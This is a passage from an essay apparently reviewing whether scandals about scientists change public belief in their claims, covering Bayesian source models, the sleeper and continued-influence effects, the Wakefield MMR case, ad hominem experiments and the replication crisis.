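John concludes that scientists have no basic duty to be transparent, open, sincere or honest. He would accept some statements that are more precise than the evidence warrants if they lead people to true beliefs, and he calls such statements "well-leading" as opposed to misleading. But he proposes that scientists should avoid "wishful speaking", which roughly means letting what they would like to be true decide what they assert. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, takes John's position to permit lying to keep the public's trust, and rejects it. According to Figdor, John does accept that honesty should be the default.

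Moore compares well-leading to the habits of American doctors in 1961, when a survey suggested that 90% of those who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient. He objects on practical grounds that well-leading works only while the audience doesn't know about it. It also needs an audience that already trusts the experts, so it is of little use in a dispute like the one over climate change. John admits that it can backfire if exposed. A scientist who understates her uncertainties so that people won't mistake them for a scandal risks causing a real one later.

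Concealment also undermines the second view. People can judge a claim by its evidence only if they, or somebody they trust, can see that evidence. A scientist who withholds her data makes everyone depend on her word, and if she is disgraced, they have no other way to judge the claim.

One can accept John's diagnosis without his remedy. In *Lying increases trust in science*, the philosopher Byron Hyde argues that openness about good news raises trust while openness about bad news lowers it, because the public idealises science. But he wants to correct this picture through education. Slater, Huxster and Bresticker, in *Understanding and Trusting Science*, argue that scientific literacy should mean understanding science as a process rather than knowing particular scientific facts. Such education would take years, and the resident has to decide this week whether to drink the water. Moore's suggestion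 is quicker. He notes that laypeople rarely judge experts without help and instead rely on "trust proxies", such as a parliamentary inquiry, a newspaper or a campaign group, that have studied the matter more closely. During the AIDS epidemic, the activist group ACT UP learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, and many people affected by the disease relied on its judgement. Proxies can have scandals too, but a good one can judge whether a scandal about experts involves faked results or only rude emails.

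### The strike-out test

A reader can apply the second view without being able to judge the science. They can list the separate lines of evidence for the claim, remove any that depend on the discredited source, and see whether the rest is convincing on its own.

Suppose there are five lines of evidence that the solvent causes kidney cancer. The likelihood ratios are invented, and the calculation treats the lines as independent.

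| Line of evidence | Likelihood ratio | Does it pass through the toxicologist? |
|---|---|---|
| Her rat experiment | 4 | Yes |
| The state health department's warning, which cites only her experiment | 1 | Yes |
| A university's experiment on kidney cells, using solvent samples that she supplied | 2 | Partly |
| A foreign cancer registry's study of factory workers | 3 | No |
| The manufacturer's own mouse study, which came out in a lawsuit | 3 | No |

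All five lines of evidence raise the resident's credence from 0.30 to 0.97. If he discards the first three, the evidence from the factory workers and the mice still supports a credence of 0.79. He should be less sure, but he should still avoid the water. If the university then tests its remaining samples and confirms they were what the toxicologist said, he can restore the cell experiment and raise his credence to 0.89. The health department's warning makes no difference at any stage because it only repeated her result.

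Without the last two studies, the same scandal would have lowered his confidence from 0.77 back to 0.30. So the test does not always support keeping the belief.

Striking a piece of evidence off the list treats it as worthless, which is harsher than most scandals deserve. Credence in the claim based on what remains is therefore usually the lowest the scandal could justify, unless the wrongdoing is itself evidence that the solvent is harmless, as faked tumour counts might be. What to strike out depends on what the scandal revealed. An affair is no reason to strike out anything, but a faulty instrument in the toxicologist's laboratory is a reason to strike out all the work that relied on it, however honest the researchers were.

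The resident can often trace these connections from reference lists, acknowledgements and funding statements, which are much easier to read than the toxicology. He should also check who compiled his list of studies. If the toxicologist did, she may have left out studies that found no effect, and those would still be missing after he removed her own work. A list from someone who disagreed with her before the scandal would be safer.

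## The view that scandals leave most people's beliefs where they were

Few residents would ever trace a toxicologist's reference lists, and most have never thought much about the solvent. The third view predicts that the leaked emails will hardly change what most residents believe about the water. More generally, it predicts that a scandal's average effect on belief in a danger is small, depends on people's politics, and soon fades.

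Scandals might leave most people's beliefs unchanged for four reasons. People may not hear about the scandal. They may interpret it to suit their side, or focus more on politicians and the economy. If it does change their minds, they may later forget why.

### People who never hear about it

A scandal can directly change only the beliefs of people who learn of it. In May 2026, the health-research organisation KFF (2026) asked 2,480 US adults how often they had followed news about political, societal or local issues in the past year. Forty-one percent said basically every day, and 16% said less than once a month or not at all.

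Even prominent news can leave people confused. SSRS's *Public not highly knowledgeable about safety of MMR vaccine* describes an August 2025 survey, taken during a year of measles outbreaks, in which Americans were confused about whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the country's top health official, recommends measles vaccination for children. People are much less likely to notice a rude email from a toxicologist. Most Americans had not heard of even the Climategate emails soon after their release.

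A scandal changes average belief less when many people never hear about it or soon forget it. Suppose every resident who hears about the leak lowers his credence from 0.79 to 0.50, the correct change under the source model in the earlier example. If one resident in four hears about it, the town's average credence falls by 0.07. If half of those people have forgotten the leak a year later and returned to their old opinion, the average is less than 0.04 below where it started. KFF's national poll has a margin of error of 3 percentage points, so a survey of that size could barely detect the difference.

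This explains why the average change in belief is small, but it doesn't show that informed people ignore scandals. They might react as the source model predicts. They also include the journalists, councillors and campaigners who shape other people's opinions, so a scandal that only a tenth of the public notices could still change what the rest hear about the danger over the following years.

### People who had already chosen their experts

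In a study described in *Why 'scientific consensus' fails to persuade* (2010), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested whether people's values affect whom they regard as an expert. Participants imagined that a friend who wanted to understand climate change had asked them whether the author of a book on the subject was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. The author had a doctorate from one major university, a post at another, and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers kept these credentials the same and varied whether the author thought the risk was high or low.

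The researchers also sorted participants by worldview. Hierarchical individualists respect traditional authority and dislike restrictions on business, while egalitarian communitarians distrust inequality and think society should restrain commerce. According to The Journalist's Resource, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted the author as an expert when he stressed the dangers of global warming, and 86% of hierarchical individualists accepted him when he said the risk was low. When a scientist said concealed guns were very dangerous, 80% of egalitarian communitarians thought he was an expert, compared with 23% of hierarchical individualists.

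The experiment varied the scientist's conclusion but not his conduct, so it bears on scandals only indirectly. But if people choose their experts this way, a scandal will do little to change their beliefs. Suppose half the town dislikes environmental regulation and gave the toxicologist only a 0.2 chance of being reliable, while the other half gave her 0.9. Everyone's prior for the danger is 0.30, as in the earlier examples. Her critics think the email confirms what they suspected and lower their estimate of her reliability to 0.1, so their credence in the danger falls from 0.39 to 0.34. Her supporters call the leak a smear and lower their estimate only to 0.85, so their credence falls from 0.89 to 0.84. Both credences fall by 0.05, so the two sides disagree about the water as much as before, and both can cite the email as evidence of what the other side is like.

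Kahan and colleagues attribute their results to people's values, which would make this motivated reasoning, or judging evidence more leniently when it supports what one already wants to believe. The same pattern could arise without any wish to believe something. For example, two residents might both give the toxicologist a 0.8 chance of being reliable before she speaks, while one puts the probability that the solvent causes cancer at 0.05 and the other at 0.95. When she warns that it does, by Bayes' theorem the first resident should lower his estimate of her reliability to 0.29, because someone who says what seems obviously false is probably unreliable, and the second should raise his to 0.88. The difference matters for predictions about scandals, because strong enough evidence will change the minds of people who are only following their prior beliefs but may not change the minds of people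 who are protecting a group identity.

Researchers also disagree about how strongly worldview controls belief. Van der Linden (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion*, points out that, on Kahan's account, telling the public about a scientific consensus should push the two sides further apart, and argues that this has mostly not happened. Van der Linden was defending his own research against Kahan's criticism, so neither man is neutral, but van der Linden's objection is a good one. If people can accept a consensus their side dislikes, they might also accept bad news about an expert their side likes.

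### Politicians and the economy

Beliefs about a danger often change around the time of a scandal for reasons unrelated to the scandal. One is an elite cue, in which a politician or other leader signals to followers what to think. Another is the economy. People who fear losing their jobs may worry less about a slow or distant danger, and if the solvent manufacturer is the town's largest employer, they also have a reason to hope that the water is safe.

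In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins combined 74 American surveys into a quarterly measure of concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. They compared changes in this measure with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, cues from political leaders, campaigning by advocacy groups and economic conditions. Political cues and the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage also had an effect, but it largely followed the other two. Extreme weather had no effect, and new scientific information had very little.

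Nine years of quarterly data gives just 36 observations, which makes it hard to separate causes that tend to change together. Concern is also different from belief, since someone can remain sure that the planet is warming while worrying more about their mortgage.

Scandals can also change beliefs through elite cues, so treating the two as rival explanations can be misleading. For example, a senator might use a leaked email to attack a regulation. If voters believe the risk claim less after hearing the speech, the scandal affected them through the senator, and a statistical model that attributes the whole change to the speech would understate the scandal's effect. That effect depends on whether the senator would have attacked the regulation just as successfully without the email, which is hard to determine from time-series data.

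### Memory for the message and for its source

People who hear about a scandal and take it seriously may later drift back to their earlier beliefs. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes the classic experiment, in which students in a Yale history course read four short articles, each with the name of its supposed source at the end. One was about whether it was yet practical to build an atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated as trustworthy, while others saw the same article attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated as trustworthy.

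The main analysis used the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Immediately after reading, the share of cases in which students moved towards an article's position exceeded the share in which they moved away by 23.0 percentage points when the source was trusted, and by 6.6 points when it was not. Four weeks later the figures were 12.3 and 14.0, so trusted sources no longer had an advantage. Students had learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source, so they had apparently taken in the distrusted articles but initially withheld their agreement.

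The sleeper effect is the later recovery of a discredited message's influence. It may occur because people forget the source. After four weeks, only 55% of students who had initially disagreed with a distrusted source could name it. Hovland and Weiss argued that the effect can also occur without forgetting. A student might still be able to say who wrote the article if asked, yet not think of *Pravda* when a question about submarines comes up.

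Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called the sleeper effect notoriously difficult to obtain or replicate. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets, with an average of 18 days before the first delayed test. They measured changes in standard deviations, where researchers usually call 0.2 small. Agreement among people who had a reason to distrust a message rose by 0.08 at the later test, but people who had never seen the message shifted by the same amount. Agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21 over the same period. On average, then, distrusted messages gained no influence, and the gap closed because trusted ones lost it.

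A genuine recovery occurred only when the message was persuasive by itself and the discrediting information was strong enough to suppress most of the message's effect at first. Readers also had to be able and motivated to think about the message, for example because they saw it more than once or because it affected them personally, and they had to learn about the source after reading it. When motivated and able readers learned about the source last, the average recovery was 0.25.

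It matters whether people learn that a source is bad before or after they read its arguments. People who know from the start may not bother with the arguments, and so have nothing to remember later. Or they may read the arguments, find them convincing and ignore the warning about the source, in which case their agreement never falls and there is no drop to recover from. People who learn about the source last have already thought through the arguments. The bad news suppresses the arguments' effect for a while, but the news fades sooner than the arguments because people gave it less thought.

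In most messenger scandals, the message comes before the discrediting news, as it did with the toxicologist, who had been issuing warnings for years before the leak. But people must also have thought hard about the message, which excludes many residents. Her argument about tumours in rats may convince someone again next year, but only if they remember the argument and not just that an expert was worried.

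In the meta-analysis, people who had just learned that the source was bad still agreed with the message more than people who had never seen it, by 0.19. On average, then, the initial loss of belief did not take people back to their starting point, let alone below it. Under the source model, too, discrediting a source should not push people below that point.

These experiments are a limited guide to real scandals. Most participants were students, the typical group that learned of a bad source had 27 people, and the source was usually unreliable from the outset rather than discredited later. Real scandals also come with reminders. In a 1953 experiment that Kumkale and Albarracín include, agreement fell by 0.21 when researchers reminded people of the source just before the second test, and rose by 0.11 when they did not. Neither change was statistically reliable alone, but the direction makes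 sense, because residents will have little chance to forget the leak if newspapers mention it every time they write about the solvent.

### Discrediting a source after people believe it

A second line of memory research is on the continued influence effect, in which retracted information keeps shaping people's beliefs. In the usual experiment, people read a news story that gives a cause for an event, then read that the cause was wrong, and still rely on it when they answer questions.

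*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports an experiment with a story much like the toxicologist's. The 435 participants, in the UK, read that a waterworks had stopped taking water from a river full of dead fish. One man blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste. Another later said there was no evidence against the company. Each man was either a professional journalist who had once reported something accurately or a blogger who had once spread something false. Half the participants learned this just before reading each man's statement, and the rest learned it only after answering questions about what they thought was happening.

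Forty-five minutes later, participants who had known about the accuser in advance blamed the company more if he was a journalist than if he was a blogger. Among those who found out afterwards, the accuser's occupation made no detectable difference. The data were about six times as probable if his credibility had no effect in this group as if it had one. Yet both groups rated the bloggers as less credible when the researchers showed them the descriptions again.

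The researchers propose that readers build a mental picture of an event as they read and later answer questions from that picture. News about a source can affect what goes into the picture, but people do not go back and rebuild it unprompted. This is the closest laboratory support for the view that scandals leave beliefs alone. However, the experiment tested only a mild version of a scandal, because the blogger's earlier mistake had nothing to do with the river and nobody suggested that participants reconsider.

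An experiment with a more pointed accusation had the opposite result. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) gave 292 Americans short invented articles. In one, a researcher said that a blood-pressure drug also treats menopause symptoms, and a gynaecologist then revealed that the researcher had not disclosed funding from the drug's manufacturer. Ecker, Prike and colleagues measured how much people relied on such claims on a scale from 0 to 10.

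| What the article contained | Average reliance on the claim |
|---|---|
| No claim | 4.11 |
| The claim, unchallenged | 6.87 |
| The claim, then a conflict of interest | 5.17 |
| The claim, then a correction | 4.62 |
| The claim, then both | 4.17 |

Revealing the conflict of interest after the claim still removed about 60% of the claim's effect. In a second experiment with 564 people, revealing a history of false claims reduced the effect about as much.

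The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Ecker and colleagues began asking questions after a one-minute word puzzle, so their result doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Their articles also included an instruction to disregard the claim, which most news reports about a scandal don't. Finally, an undisclosed payment from the drug's maker is much more relevant to the claim than a blogger's unrelated error. A resident may therefore revise his opinion of the water at once if he learns that a filter company secretly paid the toxicologist, but may not think to if he learns that she was wrong about something else.

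Neither experiment shows what the resident will believe after six months. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) offers a hint from a related subject, warning labels on fake news. The labels helped briefly, but partisan bias returned with time. Ecker and colleagues also cite a study in which correcting COVID-19 misinformation worked if the corrector was credible, but discrediting the people who spread vaccine misinformation did not change participants' beliefs about vaccines.

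### Andrew Wakefield and the MMR vaccine

The best-known real case also involves vaccines. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. Wakefield told the press that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) might be responsible. A journalist later revealed that Wakefield had received money through a lawyer preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers. In 2010 *The Lancet* retracted the paper, and Britain's General Medical Council found Wakefield guilty of serious professional misconduct and struck him off the medical register.

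The discrediting could hardly have been more thorough. The misconduct was in the research at issue, official bodies confirmed it, and large studies by other scientists found no link between the vaccine and autism. Under the source model, belief in the danger should have returned to the prior, and the large studies should have taken it much lower. Yet KFF's surveys show that the claim is still widespread.

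| US adults, on the claim that MMR vaccines "have been proven to cause autism in children" | June 2023 | January 2025 | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard or read it | 65% | 63% | 63% | 66% |
| Say it is definitely or probably true | 24% | 24% | 25% | 26% |
| Say it is definitely false | 32% | 33% | 34% | 33% |

Sixteen years after the retraction, a quarter of American adults lean towards believing the claim. Only 4% say that it is definitely true, and 61% choose "probably true" or "probably false", so most people hold their opinion loosely. Their opinion still seems to affect what they do. According to KFF, 57% of parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended vaccine for a child thought the claim was true, compared with 30% of parents who had kept up to date. Some of the parents who skipped or delayed a vaccine may have adopted the belief to justify their decision.

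The table shows that exposing the source of the claim did not eliminate belief in it, but it does not show that the scandal had no effect. KFF's series on this question starts 13 years after the retraction, so belief could have fallen sharply in 2010 and levelled off before the first survey.

Memory cannot be the whole reason, because Americans aged 18 to 29 in May 2026 were babies or not yet born when the paper came out in 1998. They cannot have believed Wakefield then and later forgotten his disgrace. They must have got the claim from somebody else, and many have probably never heard his name. Once a claim has spread, discrediting the person who first made it does little to change the beliefs of those who learned it from others. People could likewise keep believing the toxicologist's warning after she is discredited, whether or not it is true.

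Some other beliefs about vaccines have changed. KFF found that the share of adults who think mRNA vaccines can change a person's DNA fell from 30% to 24% between April 2025 and May 2026. The share who think COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus rose from 20% to 27% between June 2023 and May 2026. The steady figures for MMR and autism therefore don't just reflect people always giving pollsters the same answers about vaccines.

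A different survey suggests that views of MMR have worsened. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,699 adults in August 2025, according to CIDRAP's *Support for measles vaccination drops amid growing confusion about the disease*. SSRS reports that 82% would recommend the MMR vaccine for eligible children in their household, down from 90% in November 2024, and that significantly fewer people than in recent years knew that such vaccines do not cause autism. These results may differ from KFF's because KFF asks whether anyone has "proven" a link, and a person who has recently begun to wonder about autism could still answer no.

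The decline may reflect a general sense that the government had come to doubt vaccines after Kennedy, who had long questioned them, became health secretary. The timing is consistent with people taking cues from political leaders, and no new scandal about Wakefield or his critics explains the decline. But the same survey found that the public was confused about what Kennedy recommends, so people were not simply following a clear instruction.

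### What would refute this view

The view that scandals barely affect belief is only worth holding if some evidence could count against it, and there is a risk that none could. If belief stays flat, its defenders can say that people did not notice the scandal or did not care. If belief falls, they can blame a politician or a recession. If it falls and then recovers, they can say that people forgot.

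This view rules out a lasting change in belief among attentive people with no prior political stake in the claim. Neither inattention nor partisan loyalty would keep their beliefs the same, because they remember the scandal and have no side to defend or party leader to follow. If they become less confident in a danger after learning that the toxicologist who warned of it hid a payment, and are still less confident six months later, then scandals do change beliefs, and national polls show small average changes because few people are in that position.

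The solvent would suit a test because neither party has a position on it. Researchers could recruit people who follow local news, give them the same warning, and choose at random who later reads about the scandal. They would need to ask separately how much participants trust the toxicologist and how likely they think it is that the solvent causes cancer, then repeat the cancer question several months later without mentioning her. Comparing these participants with a control group that never sees the warning would show how much of the warning's influence survived. Hey and colleagues used an apolitical story, but with a minor fault and a delay of only 45 minutes. Ecker and colleagues used a serious conflict of interest and avoided openly political topics, but tested people almost immediately.

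## Do people mark down the claim or only the person?

When a toxicologist turns out to have faked data, a resident could lose all respect for her and stay just as worried about the solvent she studied. Most polls measure only trust in scientists. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, asked about the claims themselves. They gave 439 American college students scientific claims that were invented or obscure, so that few students would already have an opinion. In one, a Dr. Martinez at the University of Oklahoma said that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers.

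Some claims appeared alone, and others came with an added sentence that attacked the study, the scientist or both. Students rated each claim from 1 ("strongly favor") to 6 ("strongly oppose"), and the instructions told them to judge whether the claim was true, not what they thought of the scientist. Each student saw six claims alone and six with an attack, one of each kind. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 199 American adults aged 23 to 83.

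The table shows how many points average acceptance of a claim fell on the six-point scale. Its wording comes from the foot-powder example, but the figures are averages over 12 claims.

| Added sentence | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Investigators found that Dr. Martinez fabricated data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Investigators found that he fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
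| The powder's maker has paid him as a consultant for over eight years | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| His degree is from a university known for very low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Many researchers in his field feel that he is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The falls in the first four rows are moderate, between 0.39 and 0.65 standard deviations. The falls in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. So people did mark down the claim, at least when the accusation concerned fraud or money.

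### Fraud and money

Barnes and colleagues predicted that attacks on the study would do more damage than attacks on the scientist alone, but they found no reliable difference among the first four rows. The four attacks may still differ in strength. Among adults, fraud in an earlier paper lowered acceptance by 0.93 points and a missing control group lowered it by 0.57, and a larger sample might have confirmed that gap.

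Fraud in an old paper did as much harm as fraud in the research at issue. Under the source model, the two should have similar effects. Suppose a resident's prior is 0.30 and the toxicologist's warning has raised his credence to 0.79. If she faked the solvent data, her report is worthless and he should return to 0.30. If she instead faked an old pesticide study and he now gives her only a 0.1 chance of being reliable, he should drop to 0.34. Barnes and colleagues similarly suggest that after one serious accusation, people may have little trust left to lose.

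The result for money is harder to reconcile with the model. A consultancy gives Dr. Martinez a motive to praise the powder but is not evidence that he cheated. In the earlier example, learning that a toxicologist had a financial motive lowered credence from 0.79 to 0.68, less than a quarter of the fall that faked data would justify. Yet participants penalised the consultancy and the fraud about equally. Either they read eight years of payments as a sign of dishonesty, overreacted to the money, or underreacted to the fraud. The ratings don't show which, because a six-point scale of favour and opposition does not translate into probabilities.

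Other studies also find that people discount claims from scientists with a financial stake. Barnes and colleagues cite one in which Americans were more confident in a new drug's safety when a university had funded the research than when a drug company had. Experiments on research with food-industry partners had similar results. In Barnes and colleagues' own experiment, however, the finding suited whoever was paying in every conflict-of-interest case. They therefore didn't test how people respond when a manufacturer's scientist reports that the product is dangerous. According to the source model, such a scientist should be especially convincing.

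### Competence

Participants barely reacted to the news that a scientist was sloppy or badly educated. This is strange, because a careless toxicologist can be as wrong about kidney cancer as a dishonest one. Drawing on a well-known theory that divides trust into ability, benevolence and integrity, Barnes and colleagues suggest that accusations about ability may do less damage than accusations about the other two.

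The wording suggests a simpler explanation, that the experiment compared strong evidence of dishonesty with weak evidence of incompetence. A National Science Foundation ethics committee had found fraud, while only the opinion of "many" colleagues supported the charge of sloppiness. And the University of Oklahoma had hired Dr. Martinez, whatever the standards of the university that gave him his degree.

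In Oaksford and Hahn's *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (2013), a blunter charge of incompetence did change people's judgements. In short dialogues, one character has heard somebody argue that Ford cars drive better, and a second objects that this person "doesn't know the first thing about cars". Participants rated how convinced the first character should be. When that character had started out strongly believing the claim, the average rating fell from 0.66 to 0.51. A resident would probably also react if an official inquiry found that the toxicologist's laboratory had mixed up its samples for years.

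### What one sentence leaves out

The participants in Barnes and colleagues' experiment had only Dr. Martinez's word about the foot powder. They had no test results from anyone else, no reply from him to the accusation, and no commentary from newspapers or politicians. Any of these could weaken or strengthen the effect of a real scandal.

Oaksford and Hahn calculate how much existing knowledge should matter when a source is discredited. In one example, someone with no opinion about a company hears its owner recommend it as an investment. If the listener assumes the owner is almost perfectly reliable, their confidence that the investment is good rises from 0.5 to 0.995. The listener then learns that the owner is a sociopath and gives him only an even chance of being reliable, so their confidence falls to 0.75. In another example, a patient who is already 0.8 sure that she should give up smoking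 hears the same advice from her doctor, then learns that the doctor smokes. The same loss of reliability lowers her confidence only from 0.999 to 0.92. Claims about unfamiliar chemicals resemble the investment example, so Barnes and colleagues probably measured close to the largest effect such accusations can have. The effect is probably smaller for vaccines or the climate, because most people have heard about them from many sources.

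Barnes and colleagues also took every rating within moments of the attack, so they could not have detected a sleeper effect. Because they did not ask how much participants trusted Dr. Martinez, their results can't show whether he lost more credibility than his claim did.

Barnes and colleagues argue that questionnaire ratings can reflect behaviour, because in an earlier experiment of theirs, ratings of this kind matched people's choices between prescription drugs. In their summary of the study, *Ad hominem attacks on scientists are just as likely to undermine public faith*, they ask for tests with different materials and methods. Experiments by Ecker and colleagues partly meet that request, because they used whole articles instead of single sentences and still found a large effect.

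### Whether the discount is the right size

A fall in belief could come from careful reasoning or from dislike of the person. Researchers can try to tell these apart by working out how far belief ought to fall and comparing that with the fall people report.

In *Because Hitler did it!* (2012), summarised on PhilArchive, Harris, Hsu and Madsen study the crude "ad Hitlerum" argument, which rejects an idea because Hitler supported it. By Bayes' theorem, this is good reasoning only to the extent that Hitler was more likely to support bad ideas than good ones. If a listener thinks Hitler would have backed 60% of bad transport policies and 30% of good ones, his support should double the odds that a policy is bad. If the figures are 60% and 55%, his support should change the odds very little.

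In three experiments, participants' judgments of the argument varied with the probabilities that should affect them. The researchers also calculated what participants should conclude from their own estimates of those probabilities. This is a demanding test because the researchers could not adjust any numbers to make the theory fit the data. The results support the idea that people weigh an attack by how informative it is. But the argument invoked Hitler, who was not an expert vouching for a factual claim, so the results don't show that people would weigh a scandal about a toxicologist correctly.

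Oaksford and Hahn's dialogues are closer to that case, because the speaker's reliability comes into question. The study was small: 32 psychology students at Birkbeck College in London each judged 16 dialogues. The average rating of how strongly the character should believe the claim was 0.50 before the personal attack and 0.37 after it. The source model fitted the ratings very well, but it had more room to do so than in the Hitler experiments, because Oaksford and Hahn inferred the character's prior belief from the ratings instead of asking participants for it. Participants also judged what a fictional character should think, which may differ from what they would think themselves.

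The same experiment suggests that people can find a personal attack convincing even when they consider it unfair. In earlier work by the argumentation theorist Frans van Eemeren and colleagues, people had rated personal attacks as less reasonable than a legitimate reply, particularly in scientific discussions. Oaksford and Hahn reused those attacks and found that charges of hypocrisy or a hidden interest were as convincing as a legitimate reply. So a resident might think a newspaper was wrong to print the toxicologist's emails and still believe her less after reading them.

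In a follow-up experiment, Bhatai and Oaksford (2015) tested how much ad hominem attacks change belief (*Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem and a Bayesian congruent prior model*). They conclude that people are very sensitive to whether an attack is relevant evidence. They also doubt that people can suppress this sensitivity when asked, for instance when a judge tells jurors to ignore a witness's bad character.

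### Climate researchers with high energy bills

Private conduct is a better test of whether people separate the claim from the person, because it usually has no bearing on whether the claim is true. The most common charge of this kind against climate scientists is hypocrisy, because many of them fly a great deal while urging others to burn less fuel.

*Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* (2016), by Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber, reports two large online surveys. Participants read about a climate researcher who advises people to fly less, save energy at home and take public transport. They found researchers with large carbon footprints much less credible than those with small ones, and their intentions to save energy depended strongly on how credible they found the researcher. In Indiana University's announcement, *IU research shows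 climate scientists are more credible when they practice what they preach* (2016), Attari says that climate researchers, including herself and her two co-authors, need to cut their own emissions.

Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, repeated the test with 3,646 Americans and added a question about policy. Participants imagined a talk by a leading climate researcher with more than 150 publications, who recommended saving energy and supported one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. An audience member asked about the speaker's own home. He replied either that it was modest, with efficient appliances and green electricity, or that it was large, with a high energy bill and no efficient appliances or green electricity. The researchers chose his answer at random.

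The effect on credibility was large. On a scale from −1 to +1, the researcher with the modest home averaged 0.51 and the one with the large home averaged 0.07. In 2016, the averages for the same comparison were 0.55 and 0.00.

This score averages six items, one of which is "I believe that the researcher's behavior is consistent with their advice". Anyone who understood the story would answer that item differently for the two homes. Moving from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" on that item alone lowers the score by 0.33, which is most of the observed gap of 0.44. Only one item is directly about the researcher's authority on climate science, and Attari and colleagues do not report it separately. Some participants may have thought he was a hypocrite but still knew his subject.

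Support for his policy fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, it fell by only 0.07 points, which could easily be chance. Similarly, if the resident already has several reasons to want cleaner water, the toxicologist's hypocrisy should do little to change his mind about a filtration plant.

Attari and colleagues estimate that 32% of people who gave the researcher the lowest possible credibility score intended to save energy at home, compared with 92% of those who gave him the highest. Reading about his energy bill did reduce intentions, but by less than this gap suggests. The gap is between people who rated him differently rather than people who read different stories, and those who already care about the climate are more likely both to believe a climate scientist and to turn down the heating. The statistical model accounts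 for only some of these differences.

Belief in the danger is distinct from credibility, intentions, and policy support. Someone may decide not to insulate the attic because an expert's example suggests that it is too much trouble, but still believe that the planet is warming. Attari and colleagues asked participants whether climate change was happening after they had read about the researcher's home. They used the answers to help predict credibility and policy support, but did not report whether the two groups answered differently. They published their data, so anyone could make that comparison.

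Medvecky and Curtin's results give reason to expect some effect on belief, though the experiment on abusive comments suggests it would be small.

Attari and colleagues also tested whether a hypocrite can regain credibility. In a survey of 1,772 people, some read about a researcher who used to consume a lot of energy but had since cut back. He was about as credible as a researcher with a small footprint, even when he had only fitted efficient light bulbs and adjusted his thermostat. Attari and colleagues describe this as regained credibility, but participants learned of the fault and the reform together, so none of them had lost faith in him first. The experiment shows that people forgive a fault that is already in the past when they hear of it, but not that an apology next month would win back the residents who stopped listening to the toxicologist this week.

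### Dominic Cummings and the lockdown

A hypocrite's private conduct can also damage an institution. In May 2020, British newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, Prime Minister Boris Johnson's chief adviser, had driven about 260 miles from London to Durham during the national lockdown, after his wife fell ill. At the time, the government was telling people to stay at home.

Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright were already running a large repeated survey of people's lives during the pandemic when the story broke. In *The Cummings effect* (*The Lancet*, 2020), they used answers from about 40,000 people in England, Scotland and Wales, who rated their confidence in their government's handling of the epidemic from 1 to 7. In England, confidence in the UK government fell within days and had not recovered when the analysis ended in June. People in Scotland and Wales rated their devolved governments,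 and their confidence showed no comparable fall.

The comparison with Scotland and Wales makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary before-and-after poll. If a general change in the pandemic had been responsible, confidence should have dropped there too. The comparison is imperfect because the three governments were also beginning to ease their lockdowns in different ways and at different speeds.

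The survey question was about the government, not about whether the virus was dangerous. One person who was furious with Cummings might have concluded that the rules were unnecessary, since a well-informed insider had ignored them, while another might have become more afraid because the people in charge of the response now looked less competent. Both would have given the government a lower score. Newspapers that took the fall as a sign that the public had stopped taking COVID-19 seriously were drawing a conclusion that this question could not support.

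### Failed replications and retractions

Trust in a whole field can fall without anyone having misbehaved. In the 2010s, psychologists repeated many well-known experiments and often failed to get the original results. Anvari and Lakens, in *The replicability crisis and public trust in psychological science* (2018), studied 1,129 mostly European participants. One group read about these failures, a second also read about the questionable research practices behind them, and a third read about both and about the reforms psychologists were proposing. All three trusted past psychological research less than a control group did.

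News of reforms did not help. The group that read about them was the only one that trusted *future* research less than the control group did, although it did not differ reliably from the other two informed groups. One possible reason is that a long list of remedies makes a problem sound serious.

Wingen, Berkessel and Englich found in *No Replication, No Trust?* (2020) that low replicability reduced trust in psychology across their studies. They then tried to restore trust by describing greater openness, explaining why replications fail, and reporting that replication rates had since improved. None of these reliably worked, though they say their samples may have been too small to detect modest benefits.

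The contrast with the climate researcher who changed his light bulbs may exist because his reform ended the fault completely. Someone who now uses little energy is no longer a hypocrite about energy. Better methods in psychology cannot repair studies already in print, so readers have good reason to keep doubting them. Neither replication study tracked whether people stopped believing a particular psychological claim.

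A failed replication may hurt a scientist's reputation less than the scientist expects. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* cites earlier research in which people overestimated how badly others would think of them for being wrong in public or for admitting it.

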